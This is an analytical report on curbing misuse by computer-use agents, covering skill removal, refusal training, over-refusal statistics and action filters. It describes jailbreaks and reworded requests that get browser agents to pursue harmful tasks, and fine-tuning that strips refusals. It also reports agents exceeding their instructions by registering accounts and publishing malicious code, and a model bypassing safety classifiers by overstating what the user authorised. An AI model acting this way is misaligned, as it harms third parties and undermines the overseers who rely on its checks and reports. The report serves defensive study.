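| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
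|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 73.8% | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial success | 22.8% | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

CyberGym scores stayed flat while programming improved, which is the best evidence that the reduction worked. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. The two skills usually rise together, so something may have held the cyber skill back.

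But the evidence is weak. The fall on CyberGym amounts to about ten of 1,507 tasks, which could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 5's score later fell much further on the same test, by more than 12 points, though Anthropic reported no attempt to reduce its skill. Partial success on Firefox rose by about half, and by more if the 45.2% that *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives for Opus 4.7 is right. Complete exploits were too rare to show anything, at about two and three in 250 attempts. To tell what the experiment achieved, people outside Anthropic would need a copy of Opus 4.7 trained in the same way but without the reduction.

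Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, doesn't settle the matter. Opus 4.7 scored 96%, which *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes as level with Opus 4.6. *Section 3*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives Opus 4.6 a perfect score. Even if the summary is right, the difference is only four points on a test where both models scored near the maximum.

The side effects are equally unclear. Of the 11 benchmarks in Anthropic's launch chart, only CyberGym and BrowseComp showed lower scores. BrowseComp tests how well an agent finds information on the web, and its score fell from 83.7% to 79.3%. An agent that searches less well would be less useful to customers, but nothing shows that the reduction caused the drop. The model also refused fewer harmless requests, 0.28% compared with 0.71% before, so it hadn't simply become more cautious.

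The reduction didn't remove the skill, since Opus 4.7 still reproduced nearly three-quarters of the flaws. With Anthropic's filters switched on, that figure fell to 7.1%. Six weeks later, Opus 4.8 exceeded Opus 4.7 on all three measures in the table. In later statements, Anthropic describes leaving cyber tasks out of training and doesn't mention another attempt at reduction.

### Which agent skill to try first

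No published study appears to have removed CAPTCHA solving, scraping or account creation from a computer-use agent. The closest work either makes a language model abstain from a broad skill such as Python or deletes an agent's saved procedures.

Solving harder CAPTCHAs, such as photograph grids and sliders, is the best candidate for removal. Honest office work rarely requires it. A developer can identify the practice examples and generate as many more as it wants for the forget set, and a program can grade the result. The ReCAP experiment also suggests that much of the skill is separate from the model's other skills. Qwen3-VL-32B solved few grids or sliders before special training, and that training hardly changed its other computer skills. Puzzles that require clicking a named icon are a poor target because solving them is too similar to pressing an ordinary button.

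Even the harder puzzles use skills that legitimate tasks also need. For example, people drag sliders to set a price range and pick out photographs when they shop. The retain set should contain many such tasks, so that training removes the combination of skills found in CAPTCHAs but preserves dragging and object recognition. This may be harder with strong general models. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 80% of the slider puzzles in the same tests, and if it did so without any CAPTCHA practice, there may be little separate skill to remove.

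Scraping is the worst candidate for removal because a scraper is a short program that repeats a simple task, and an agent that couldn't write one would be useless for automating a monthly report. Account creation is nearly as bad a candidate, because most of the steps after the CAPTCHA involve filling in forms or depend on an outside resource such as a phone number. Getting around a site's limits on automated visits is more specialised, but it draws on the same persistence that helps an agent recover from an expired session, so a developer would do better to change when the agent persists than to remove its ability to persist.

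Gradient masking could also help the blind user who needs an agent to get past a picture CAPTCHA. Shilov and colleagues point out that one training run produces two models, one from before the deletion and one from after. A developer could give most customers the version without the skill and keep the other for people who show they need it. The developer would have to verify that need outside the model, keep the full version's weights secure and accept the extra training cost. Nobody has publicly tested the method on an agent.

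Removing the skill would have a modest benefit, because solving services sell answers cheaply and many websites use non-interactive checks. It would mainly protect websites from agents whose developers control the weights, since anyone who can train an open model further could teach it the skill again.

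## Training the model to refuse

A developer who can't remove an ordinary skill such as form-filling can still use refusal training to teach the model to decline some of the tasks that call for that skill.

### How the training works

Training starts with pairs of similar tasks, one harmless and one harmful. For example, the agent has to enter thirty new employees in a payroll system in one task and register thirty fake diners to review a restaurant in the other. The developer needs both kinds because a model trained only on the harmful tasks could score perfectly by refusing every task that involves a registration form.

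The simplest way to use such tasks is imitation. People or another model write a good response to each task, and training makes the model more likely to produce that response. For an agent, a good response may be a sequence of actions, such as opening a page, reading it, and stopping to tell the user what is wrong.

Preference training compares two responses to the same task, one better than the other. A common version, direct preference optimization, minimises this loss for each pair:

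**loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(better) / π₀(better) ) − log( π(worse) / π₀(worse) ) ] )**

Here π is the probability that the model gives a response, and π₀ is the corresponding probability for a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the better response more than the frozen copy did. A higher β keeps the model closer to the copy, which helps protect its other behaviour.

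In reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks and a grader, often another model, scores the attempts. The grader rewards finishing harmless tasks and declining harmful ones, and penalises declining harmless ones. The size of that penalty strongly affects how cautious the agent becomes.

Examples can't cover every case, so developers also write policies. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, the model learns the text of a safety policy and practises reasoning about how the policy applies before answering. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a published constitution. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes a similar sequence for two open Swiss models, which both went through imitation, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and preference training. The smaller model had a further stage based on a published charter.

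General agent training can work against refusal training because it rewards the agent for finishing tasks. If nearly every practice task has a correct ending, the agent gets little practice at recognising when it should stop.

### What stays in the model

Refusal training makes a model less likely to carry out harmful requests. It doesn't train the model to be worse at skills such as filling in a form, and the harmless half of the training examples still exercises those skills.

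Anthropic's test of influence campaigns shows how capable a model can be at tasks it refuses. The model runs a several-week campaign on simulated social media, where it must find phone numbers and email addresses to open accounts and then cope with bans and rate limits. The table gives median scores out of 32 for "helpful-only" versions, which have had less training to avoid harm.

| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming social divisions |
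|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The finished versions of all these models refused the task. Testing only those versions would have shown no change between Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1, even though the models' underlying skill rose almost to the top of the scale. A failure to refuse therefore becomes more dangerous with each new model. The targets were simulated users, so Anthropic treats it as an open question whether Mythos 5.1 could manipulate real people as well.

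A helpful-only model is trained separately from the finished model, starting from the same base model, so it could in principle be more skilled than the finished model. AgentHarm gives more direct evidence about the finished model's skills, since a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well on the harmful tasks it attempted as on harmless versions of those tasks.

### From chat to action

A model trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation can still pursue them when it operates a browser. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*, using BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful behaviours that involve a browser. Models that refused the requests as chatbots often pursued them as agents. After people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of the 100 behaviours, and one built on o1-preview pursued 63.

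Those models are now old. The 2025 models in CUAHarm ranged from almost never refusing to refusing more than half the time. For 2026, the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's malicious computer use test. It gives the model 112 harmful tasks to carry out in a sealed environment, using a mouse and keyboard or typed commands. The tasks cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and abuse at scale. Anthropic ran the test without its separate filters, so the results reflect the model's own refusals.

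| Model | Refused | Tasks not refused, of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.7% | 20 or 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | about 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.8% | 17 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 16 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.7% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.8% | 7 |

With 112 tasks, chance can move a rate by about five to seven points either way, so the first five models can't be reliably told apart. Opus 5's lead is more likely to be real. It let through about a third as many tasks as Opus 4.8, and it improved mostly at refusing to compile information about private individuals and to produce fraudulent documents, which bear directly on scraping and fraud.

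The improvement didn't last. Mythos 5.1, released about five weeks after Opus 5, was back at the level of Mythos 5. Later in September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its comparison of coding and computer-use agents. Refusal evidently doesn't improve automatically with general ability, so developers have to measure it for every release.

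The gap in refusals between chat and agent use has probably narrowed since BrowserART, but it is hard to say by how much. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 declined all 300 harmful requests in a chat test about elections, but as computer-use agents they failed to refuse 14% to 18% of harmful tasks. These tests cover different subjects, and some may be easier to recognise as harmful than others. A clean comparison would give a model the same requests in chat and as an agent, as Kumar and colleagues did.

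The test also has no harmless tasks, so an agent that refused everything would score 100%. A high refusal rate is only a good result if the agent also rarely refuses harmless tasks.

### Harmful jobs in harmless pieces

Someone planning a fraud can ask an agent for a customer list, then a polite letter, then a payment page, and put the pieces together themselves. If the agent judges each request separately, it may find no reason to refuse any of them.

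Developers can train the model to consider where a series of requests is heading. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 raised concerns about a request's end goal earlier than Sonnet 4.6 did, for example by asking what something was for before starting to make it. Opus 5 got better at recognising how innocent-looking content could be used for harm. When a tester asked it to write tweets reacting to a debate in the voices of several fictional people, it declined because the tweets could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. The same refusal could block a legitimate request, since a satirist might have wanted the same tweets.

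Training a model to refuse works only partly. In Anthropic's election tests, recent Claude models responded appropriately to more than 99% of single harmful requests, but to only 88% to 93% when simulated users escalated gradually over a conversation. The conversations covered different scenarios from the single requests, so spreading a request over several turns may not explain the whole drop. A model can also give away harmful information while refusing. When one user repeatedly reworded a request for a list of supporters with fabricated identities, Mythos 5.1 kept declining but described in prose how somebody could construct one.

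If an abuser splits a harmful task into pieces within one conversation, the agent can at least see all of them. If the abuser starts a new session for each piece, or takes some of them to another company's model, the agent can't see the whole task, however much refusal training it has had. Asking about purpose helps little against someone willing to lie, but it may put off a casual abuser, and an honest user can answer in a sentence.

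### Harm on the way to a harmless goal

Sometimes an agent does harm even though the user's request is harmless. Mythos 5 registered an account and published malicious code without being told to do either. A model that has learned to recognise harmful requests will not find harm in the request in such a case, because the harm first appears in the model's own plan or in something on the screen.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, studied this tendency under the name "blind goal-directedness", meaning the pursuit of a goal regardless of whether it is safe, feasible or sensible. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on OSWorld's simulated desktop, divided equally among three kinds of trap:

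- The context makes a harmless instruction harmful. For example, the user asks the agent to post the contents of a file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat.
- The instruction leaves something out. Asked to fill in a tax form so as to owe as little as possible, an agent may invent a disability for the user.
- The goal contradicts itself or is impossible, such as turning off a firewall to make a computer safer.

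The researchers recorded how often an agent intended to take the undesirable action and how often it succeeded. An AI judge assessed both and agreed with human graders 93.75% of the time.

| Model | Intended it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Computer-Use-Preview (OpenAI) | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
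| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Average of all nine models | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Llama did the least damage but showed harmful intent more often than most of the other models. Its completion rate was low because its computer skills are weak, which better general training would fix. The three models at the top of the table are the ones that Shayegani and colleagues describe as trained specifically for computer use. Such training may be able to teach some restraint, but these models also differ from the others in many other ways.

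The researchers designed the tasks to trip agents up and refined them in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the 80.8% average doesn't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. Not every failure is dangerous either. In one task, agents scroll endlessly for a YouTube video from 46 years ago. The finding about the death threat matters most for refusal training. Shayegani and colleagues write that agents post the threat when it comes from a file, but would refuse if the same words were in the instruction.

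*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes AutoElicit, a system that automates the search for such failures. It tests a harmless instruction on an agent, then uses the agent's behaviour to reword the instruction so that harm is more likely, while keeping it realistic and benign. It found hundreds of harmful behaviours in agents including Claude 4.5 Opus and OpenAI's Operator. Some of the wordings also caused harmful behaviour in other companies' agents, so the weakness isn't limited to one developer's training. Because the system searches for failures, the results show that they exist and are easy to find, but not how often customers would encounter them.

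The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent to be careful. Telling agents to consider safety, feasibility and context lowered the BLIND-ACT rate to 65.2%, and telling them to pause and reflect before acting lowered it to 61.4%. Neither instruction removed most of the problem. In some runs, an agent reasoned correctly but then acted differently, or gave the user's request as its only justification for an action.

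Training has since gone further, at least by Anthropic's own measurements. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside the limits it was given, based on tests that included impossible tasks and scenarios drawn from real incidents. Yet Opus 5.5 is also the model that refused malicious requests least often. Stopping at a harmful step and declining a harmful request are apparently separate behaviors, so a developer who trains and tests only one can't assume the model will do the other.

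### Refusals that users can remove

Refusal training protects a model only while its developer controls the weights. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a handful of examples could undo much of a model's refusal training. They also found that training on harmless data weakened refusals somewhat, so a company that adapts an open model for office work may remove part of the protection by accident.

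Refusals offer little protection when a model is released as openly as Apertus 1.5. Xu and colleagues published the weights of the finished models and of versions from earlier stages of training, including some from before the preference stage. They also published the training code and the preference data. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading, and the download system records that they did, but this can't stop anyone from changing the model afterwards.

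The same openness lets outside testers compare versions from before and after preference training to measure what that stage did to refusals and whether it affected any skills. This comparison is impossible with a closed commercial model.

One response to the problem is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, though this suits rare facts about biology more than skills like form-filling. The best open models are also some months behind the best closed ones, but many abusive steps don't need the best model. The small open model GUI-Owl finished most of the tasks on real phones and refused none, so an abuser would have had no refusals to remove. For account creation and simple frauds, refusal training in leading commercial agents mostly takes away the most convenient tool. It matters more for jobs that weak models can't finish, because it also denies abusers the strongest tool.

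### What over-refusal costs

Testers measure over-refusal by giving an agent legitimate tasks that resemble harmful ones and counting how many it declines. Anthropic tests its coding agent, Claude Code, with 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones, each repeated ten times. The legitimate ones include scanning a network and testing a website for weaknesses. The table shows the results Anthropic published in July 2026 and those it published in September after updating the test.

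| Model | Refused malicious, July | Helped with legitimate, July | Refused malicious, September | Helped with legitimate, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.4% | 99.8% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 99.8% | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 90.3% | 98.4% |

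Updating the test cut Sonnet 5's apparent over-refusal rate from 8.4% to 3.1% and lowered Opus 5's refusal rate on malicious requests by more than five percentage points. Models can therefore be compared reliably only on the same version of the test. Because the test has 61 requests, one request that a model always declines changes its score by 1.6 percentage points.

In September, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 refused malicious requests equally often, but Sonnet 5 failed to help with about three times as many legitimate ones. This difference matters because legitimate requests are presumably far more common than malicious ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 security requests are malicious and that every failure to help is a refusal. Both models would refuse about 91 of the malicious requests. Mythos 5 would also refuse about 99 legitimate ones, and Sonnet 5 about 307.

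The results also show that reducing one kind of error doesn't always increase the other. In September, Mythos 5 was at least as good as Sonnet 5 on both measures. But Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic compared it with, and refused malicious ones least often. It seems to simply comply more often, whether or not a request is malicious.

Over-refusal is now rare in chat. Opus 5 declined 0.17% of harmless election questions and 0.15% of harmless questions about child safety. These rates are averages over all users, but an agent's refusals are concentrated among people whose ordinary needs resemble abuse.

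Training a model to refuse misuse can also make it refuse people with legitimate requests. Security staff may ask an agent to test a website for weaknesses in the same words an attacker would use. Comet wouldn't submit login forms on sites that researchers had built themselves, and a cautious agent might also decline to help a journalist who collects data through volunteers' accounts. A blind user who can't get past a picture CAPTCHA loses the most from a refusal, because they may otherwise have to find a sighted person to help or give up.

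Companies can help some of these people by checking who they are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. But Mythos has the same weights as Fable, so it can still refuse approved customers because of its training. Such programmes also don't help people outside those fields, such as a blind person who wants a concert ticket.

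### A policy for opening accounts

Account creation shows how hard it is to write the line down. A developer might want the agent to open one account for its user but not many accounts in invented names. A simple policy could have four rules:

1. Open one account for the user when the user asks, with details the user supplies.
2. Before opening several accounts on one service, ask whom they are for. Continue if each is for a real person who has agreed, or if the user runs the service and needs test accounts.
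3. Decline to open accounts in invented names on somebody else's service.
4. If a task turns out to need an account that the user didn't mention, stop and ask.

The table applies the rules to eight requests.

| Request | What the agent does | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Register the user with a pharmacy | Opens the account | Yes |
| Open email accounts for the user's elderly parents | Asks, then opens them | Yes, if the parents agreed |
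| Create 100 test customers in the user's own online shop | Asks, then opens them | Yes |
| Create 100 customers in a shop the user falsely claims to own | Asks, then opens them | No |
| Join a support forum under a false name to hide from a violent former partner | Declines | No |
| Open ten invented accounts to see whether a shop charges people different prices | Declines | Debatable |
| Open one account with a stranger's stolen details | Opens the account | No |
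| Open one account in each of 200 separate sessions | Opens all 200 | No |

The policy refuses some legitimate requests and allows some harmful ones. The person hiding from a former partner has a good reason to use a false name, and many forums allow it. The developer could add an exception for a single account under a pseudonym, but an abuser could then create one account per session. The price researcher is probably breaking the shop's terms, but the research may benefit customers, and reasonable developers could disagree about whether the agent should help.

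How much the agent's questions under the second rule help depends on how well it judges the answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. Two models trained on identical rules could therefore treat the false shop owner differently, so a developer should test the policy on each model with both true and false claims.

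The fourth rule is the most dependable because it doesn't require the agent to judge anyone's honesty. It would have covered Mythos 5's registration on PyPI, and it interrupts an honest user once. No rule inside the model can catch the 200 separate sessions, because each session contains one reasonable request. Catching them requires a record of the same customer's activity across all the sessions.

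## Filtering requests and actions

An action filter works outside the model, so a developer can add one to a finished agent, change it overnight or switch it off for a trusted customer. It can also use information that the model lacks. If an agent opens one account in each of 200 sessions, each request is reasonable on its own, but a filter with a record of all 200 can detect the pattern. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Some customers object to such records. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept its private questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

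### What each filter inspects

| Filter | What it inspects | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request classifier | The text of requests and often of replies | A harmful job split into ordinary requests |
| Activation probe | The numbers inside the model as it works | Misuse unlike the examples in its training |
| Action judge | The instruction, the screen and the next action | Harm that comes only from repetition |
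| List of barred sites | The address the agent is about to open | Every site that isn't on the list |
| Pause for the user | Whatever the user looks at | Misuse that the user wants |

Fable 5's protection against cyberattacks combines a probe with a classifier. The probe screens all traffic using the model's activations, which takes little extra compute because the model already produces them. Anything suspicious goes to the classifier, a separate language model, and the results from both determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges and on attacks that automated testers generated, with extra weight on long agent tasks.

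A filter can catch almost every long task and still let the opening steps through. On ExploitBench, where the whole task is to write an exploit, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. That delay matters little for an exploit, which is useless until it works, but it would matter more for false sign-ups, because an agent can finish a simple registration in fewer than 27 turns.

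The safeguards also made deliberate evasion much harder. Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 turns to get each model to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, which had weaker filters, but only 5% with Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute still needed only a few hours to get answers to single harmful questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several harmful steps in a row, but it could not reliably get a whole long task completed.

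Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of rival frontier models. None of them targets solving CAPTCHAs, creating fake accounts or committing refund fraud, so their results are indirect evidence about how well filters would block those activities.

A list of barred sites is much simpler and almost always blocks the sites on it, but it blocks honest visits as well as abusive ones and does nothing about other sites. Claude Mythos 5 tried many email providers before it found one that let it register on PyPI, so barring the best-known providers might not have stopped it. A business can often list the permitted sites instead. For example, a payroll agent that can open only three web addresses can't register fake diners on a restaurant site.

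An agent can pause and hand control to the user at a sensitive step, such as a login, a payment or a CAPTCHA. The user types the password, so the agent never handles it, and a person solves the CAPTCHA, as the website intended. However, a blind user can't get past a picture CAPTCHA this way. Pausing also does more to protect users from their agents than to protect other people from abusive users, who will approve every step. It does limit the scale of abuse, because if each false account takes 30 seconds of a person's attention, a thousand accounts take more than eight hours.

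### Judging each action

An action judge is usually a second model that checks each step before the agent takes it. In *OSGuard* (2026), the judge receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. When it blocks an action, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same screen.

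The "unrelated" label helps when an agent strays from its task, such as by opening accounts when the user only asked for a price, but not when the user asked for the accounts. The explanation is also a risk, since a persistent agent could use it to find a version of the action that passes. While monitoring its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A judge should therefore look for permission in the user's own messages, not in the agent's summary of them.

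Models that judge the risk of actions still make many mistakes. For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites by their consequences. Following a link is safe, adding an item to a cart is low-risk, and posting a review or sending an email is high-risk. Leading models of the time labelled fewer than 60% of actions correctly and recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones. Training on the labelled actions raised the accuracy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it recognised from 20% to 76%. The trained model did worse on kinds of website that were absent from its training.

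In Zheng and colleagues' design, these labels determine when the agent pauses. The user chooses whether the agent stops at every risky action or only at high-risk ones, and can then approve the action, reject it or take over. The labels are less useful for blocking misuse, because they describe what an action does and not whether it is wrong. A false refund claim and a true one would both count as high-risk. Scraping would usually pass, because opening a page counts as safe no matter how many pages the agent opens.

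*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu et al., 2025) combines a model with fixed rules to check phone agents. The rules look for unexpected changes to system files and for sensitive text on the screen, such as card numbers and passwords. The model checks for problems the rules can't detect, such as messages that give away private information. On 204 recorded tasks, half of them unsafe, the combination did 10% to 30% better than earlier methods on several measures. A quarter of the recordings were unsafe tasks with the violation corrected, which helps to show whether a detector reacts to the harm or only to the topic.

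In the main tests, an alarm from either the rules or the model was enough to label a task unsafe. The alternative is to require both. Suppose that each catches 80% of unsafe tasks and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Unsafe tasks caught | Safe tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 96% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 0.25% |

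A developer might accept either alarm for a pause that costs the user one click, but require both before blocking a customer automatically.

More recent judges are somewhat better. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that judged single actions with 84.8% accuracy and whole tasks with 83.0%. Filters built to detect harmful text generally performed poorly on the same tests, particularly when the danger came from a series of tool uses. Another specialised judge was better than the general model it was built from at assessing whole tasks, but worse at assessing single actions.

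*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much false alarms interfere with legitimate tasks. It compares filters on safe household-style instructions and counts how many tasks the robot still completes.

| Filter | Safe tasks wrongly flagged | Safe tasks completed | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.87% | – |
| Llama Guard, before planning | 2.68% | 59.20% | 4% |
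| EMBGuard on the plan, with camera image | 18.12% | 50.67% | 18% |
| EMBGuard on the plan, text only | 26.76% | 45.15% | 27% |

The last column shows the fall in completed tasks as a share of the unfiltered total. This fall stays close to the false-alarm rate. Checking the detailed plan caused more false alarms than checking at an earlier stage, plausibly because the plan's verbs look dangerous out of context. Computer-use agents probably have the same problem, since ordinary office tasks can include "delete", "submit" and "transfer". Adding the camera image weakened the signal of danger, which reduced false alarms but also let more attacks through.

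### Why rare abuse produces many false alarms

Abuse is rare, so even an accurate filter stops more honest users than abusers. Suppose one task in 10,000 is abusive, and a filter catches 95% of abusive tasks but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million tasks, it catches 95 of the 100 abusive ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged tasks is abusive.

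The general formula is:

**share of flagged tasks that are abusive = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)**

Here *p* is the share of all tasks that are abusive, *d* is the share of abusive tasks that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless tasks that it wrongly flags. In the example, the filter would catch only five more tasks if it caught every abusive one, so a developer gains much more by lowering *f*. For half of the flagged tasks to be abusive, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless tasks.

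Checking flagged tasks a second time is one way to reduce false alarms. If a slower classifier clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real catches, about 500 false alarms and 90 catches remain. Fable 5 works this way, running a probe first and then a classifier. The second check helps less when both stages make the same mistakes.

Another way is to apply the filter only where abuse is common. Perhaps one in ten requests to open dozens of accounts on one service is abusive. In every thousand such requests, the same filter would catch 95 of the 100 abusive ones and wrongly flag nine of the 900 harmless ones.

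A filter that checks every action has more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, a task of 50 actions has about a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of being interrupted at least once. At 1% per action, the chance rises to 39%. Even at the lower rate, a task of 300 actions has a 26% chance of interruption. These figures assume independent errors. Real errors tend to cluster, because a filter that wrongly flags a button click once will probably flag it again, so fewer tasks would be interrupted but some would be interrupted repeatedly.

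The published accuracy of action judges doesn't directly give their false-alarm rate, because their errors also include dangerous actions they missed. But a judge that is wrong about 15% of the time seems unlikely to flag as few as one in a thousand harmless actions.

### What the filters cost Claude's users

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how often filters interrupt legitimate work. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker Claude model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Companies that connect their own software to the model get a refusal unless they have set up this fallback.

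The table combines Anthropic's figures with those that *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects from outside testers Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and the team behind Agents' Last Exam.

| Setting | Model | Share flagged or diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use at launch | Fable 5 | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | Fable 5 | About 8% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line coding | Fable 5 | 20.9% of trials |
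| FrontierBench, hard science and engineering | Fable 5 | 42% of calls, in 26% of trials |
| FrontierBench | Opus 5 | 5% of calls, in 4% of trials |
| FrontierBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Agents' Last Exam, long professional tasks | Fable 5 | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Fable 5 | Nearly 100% |

The figure for the share of Agents' Last Exam tasks that the filter diverted may be too high. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, 17.6% of those the filter diverted and 22.0% overall. These pass rates would fit a diverted share of about 15%.

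Part of the spread arises because some figures count flagged calls and others count affected sessions. One flagged call in a session of 100 is only 1% of the calls, but the whole session counts as affected. On FrontierBench, Fable 5's share of flagged calls was higher than its share of flagged trials. This could happen if the flagged trials were longer than average, or if the classifier kept flagging later calls once suspicious material was in the conversation.

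The subject of the work matters more. FrontierBench's 74 tasks include computational biology, and when Fable 5 launched, its classifiers covered almost all biology. Agents also work by typing commands, which can look like hacking. Most people's sessions involve neither biology nor typed commands, so a filter can be barely noticeable on average and still make the model almost useless to a biologist.

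Anthropic also chose to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A user whose harmless biology task is flagged will therefore see an over-refusal, even when the classifier has followed its rules correctly.

Opus 5's filters are narrower in scope than Fable 5's. On FrontierBench, they affected 85% fewer trials, matching Anthropic's forecast that they would intervene "around 85 percent less often", quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model*. The lower rate doesn't prove that the filters became better at telling honest users from abusers, because they also permit more. Anthropic says Opus 5 is allowed to look for security flaws in source code, which Fable 5 is not, and has the same biology protections as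 Opus 4.8. According to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5*, the filters still block scanning compiled programs for flaws, testing systems by breaking into them, and writing exploits. Anthropic could permit more partly because Opus 5, despite having cyber skills that its training didn't target, is weaker than Fable 5's underlying model at exploiting flaws.

The blogger thezvi asked why Anthropic couldn't apply the improvement to Fable 5 too. Two weeks after Opus 5's release, Anthropic did something similar for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, so the FrontierBench figure of 42% is probably out of date. With advice from experts, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then produced new training examples from those rules. Questions about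 symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. A developer who filters account creation could likewise start by writing down the harmless cases, such as creating test customers in the user's own shop.

Filters can also become stricter. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards and the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic restored it on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

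How much a false alarm lowers performance depends on whether another model answers the blocked request. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, the same model without these filters, and 82.7% for the weaker Opus 4.8. The filters thus seem to have removed most of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, though with 445 trials each, chance could explain much of the difference. The loss can be far greater without a fallback model. Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and at 55.56% when each blocked question counted as a failure.

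Falling back to a weaker model works against cyberattacks because the weaker model is much worse at the dangerous part. It would do little against false sign-ups or refund fraud, since any model good enough to take over the task can also fill in the forms. For ordinary skills like these, the developer has to block or pause the task, so a false alarm disrupts an honest user more than falling back to a weaker model would.

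### Verified access and a locked-out defender

A developer can loosen the filters for customers whose identity and work it has checked. Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program get a version of Opus 5 with fewer security restrictions, and a similar programme gives life scientists looser biology safeguards. The check takes place outside the conversation, so lying to the agent doesn't affect it.

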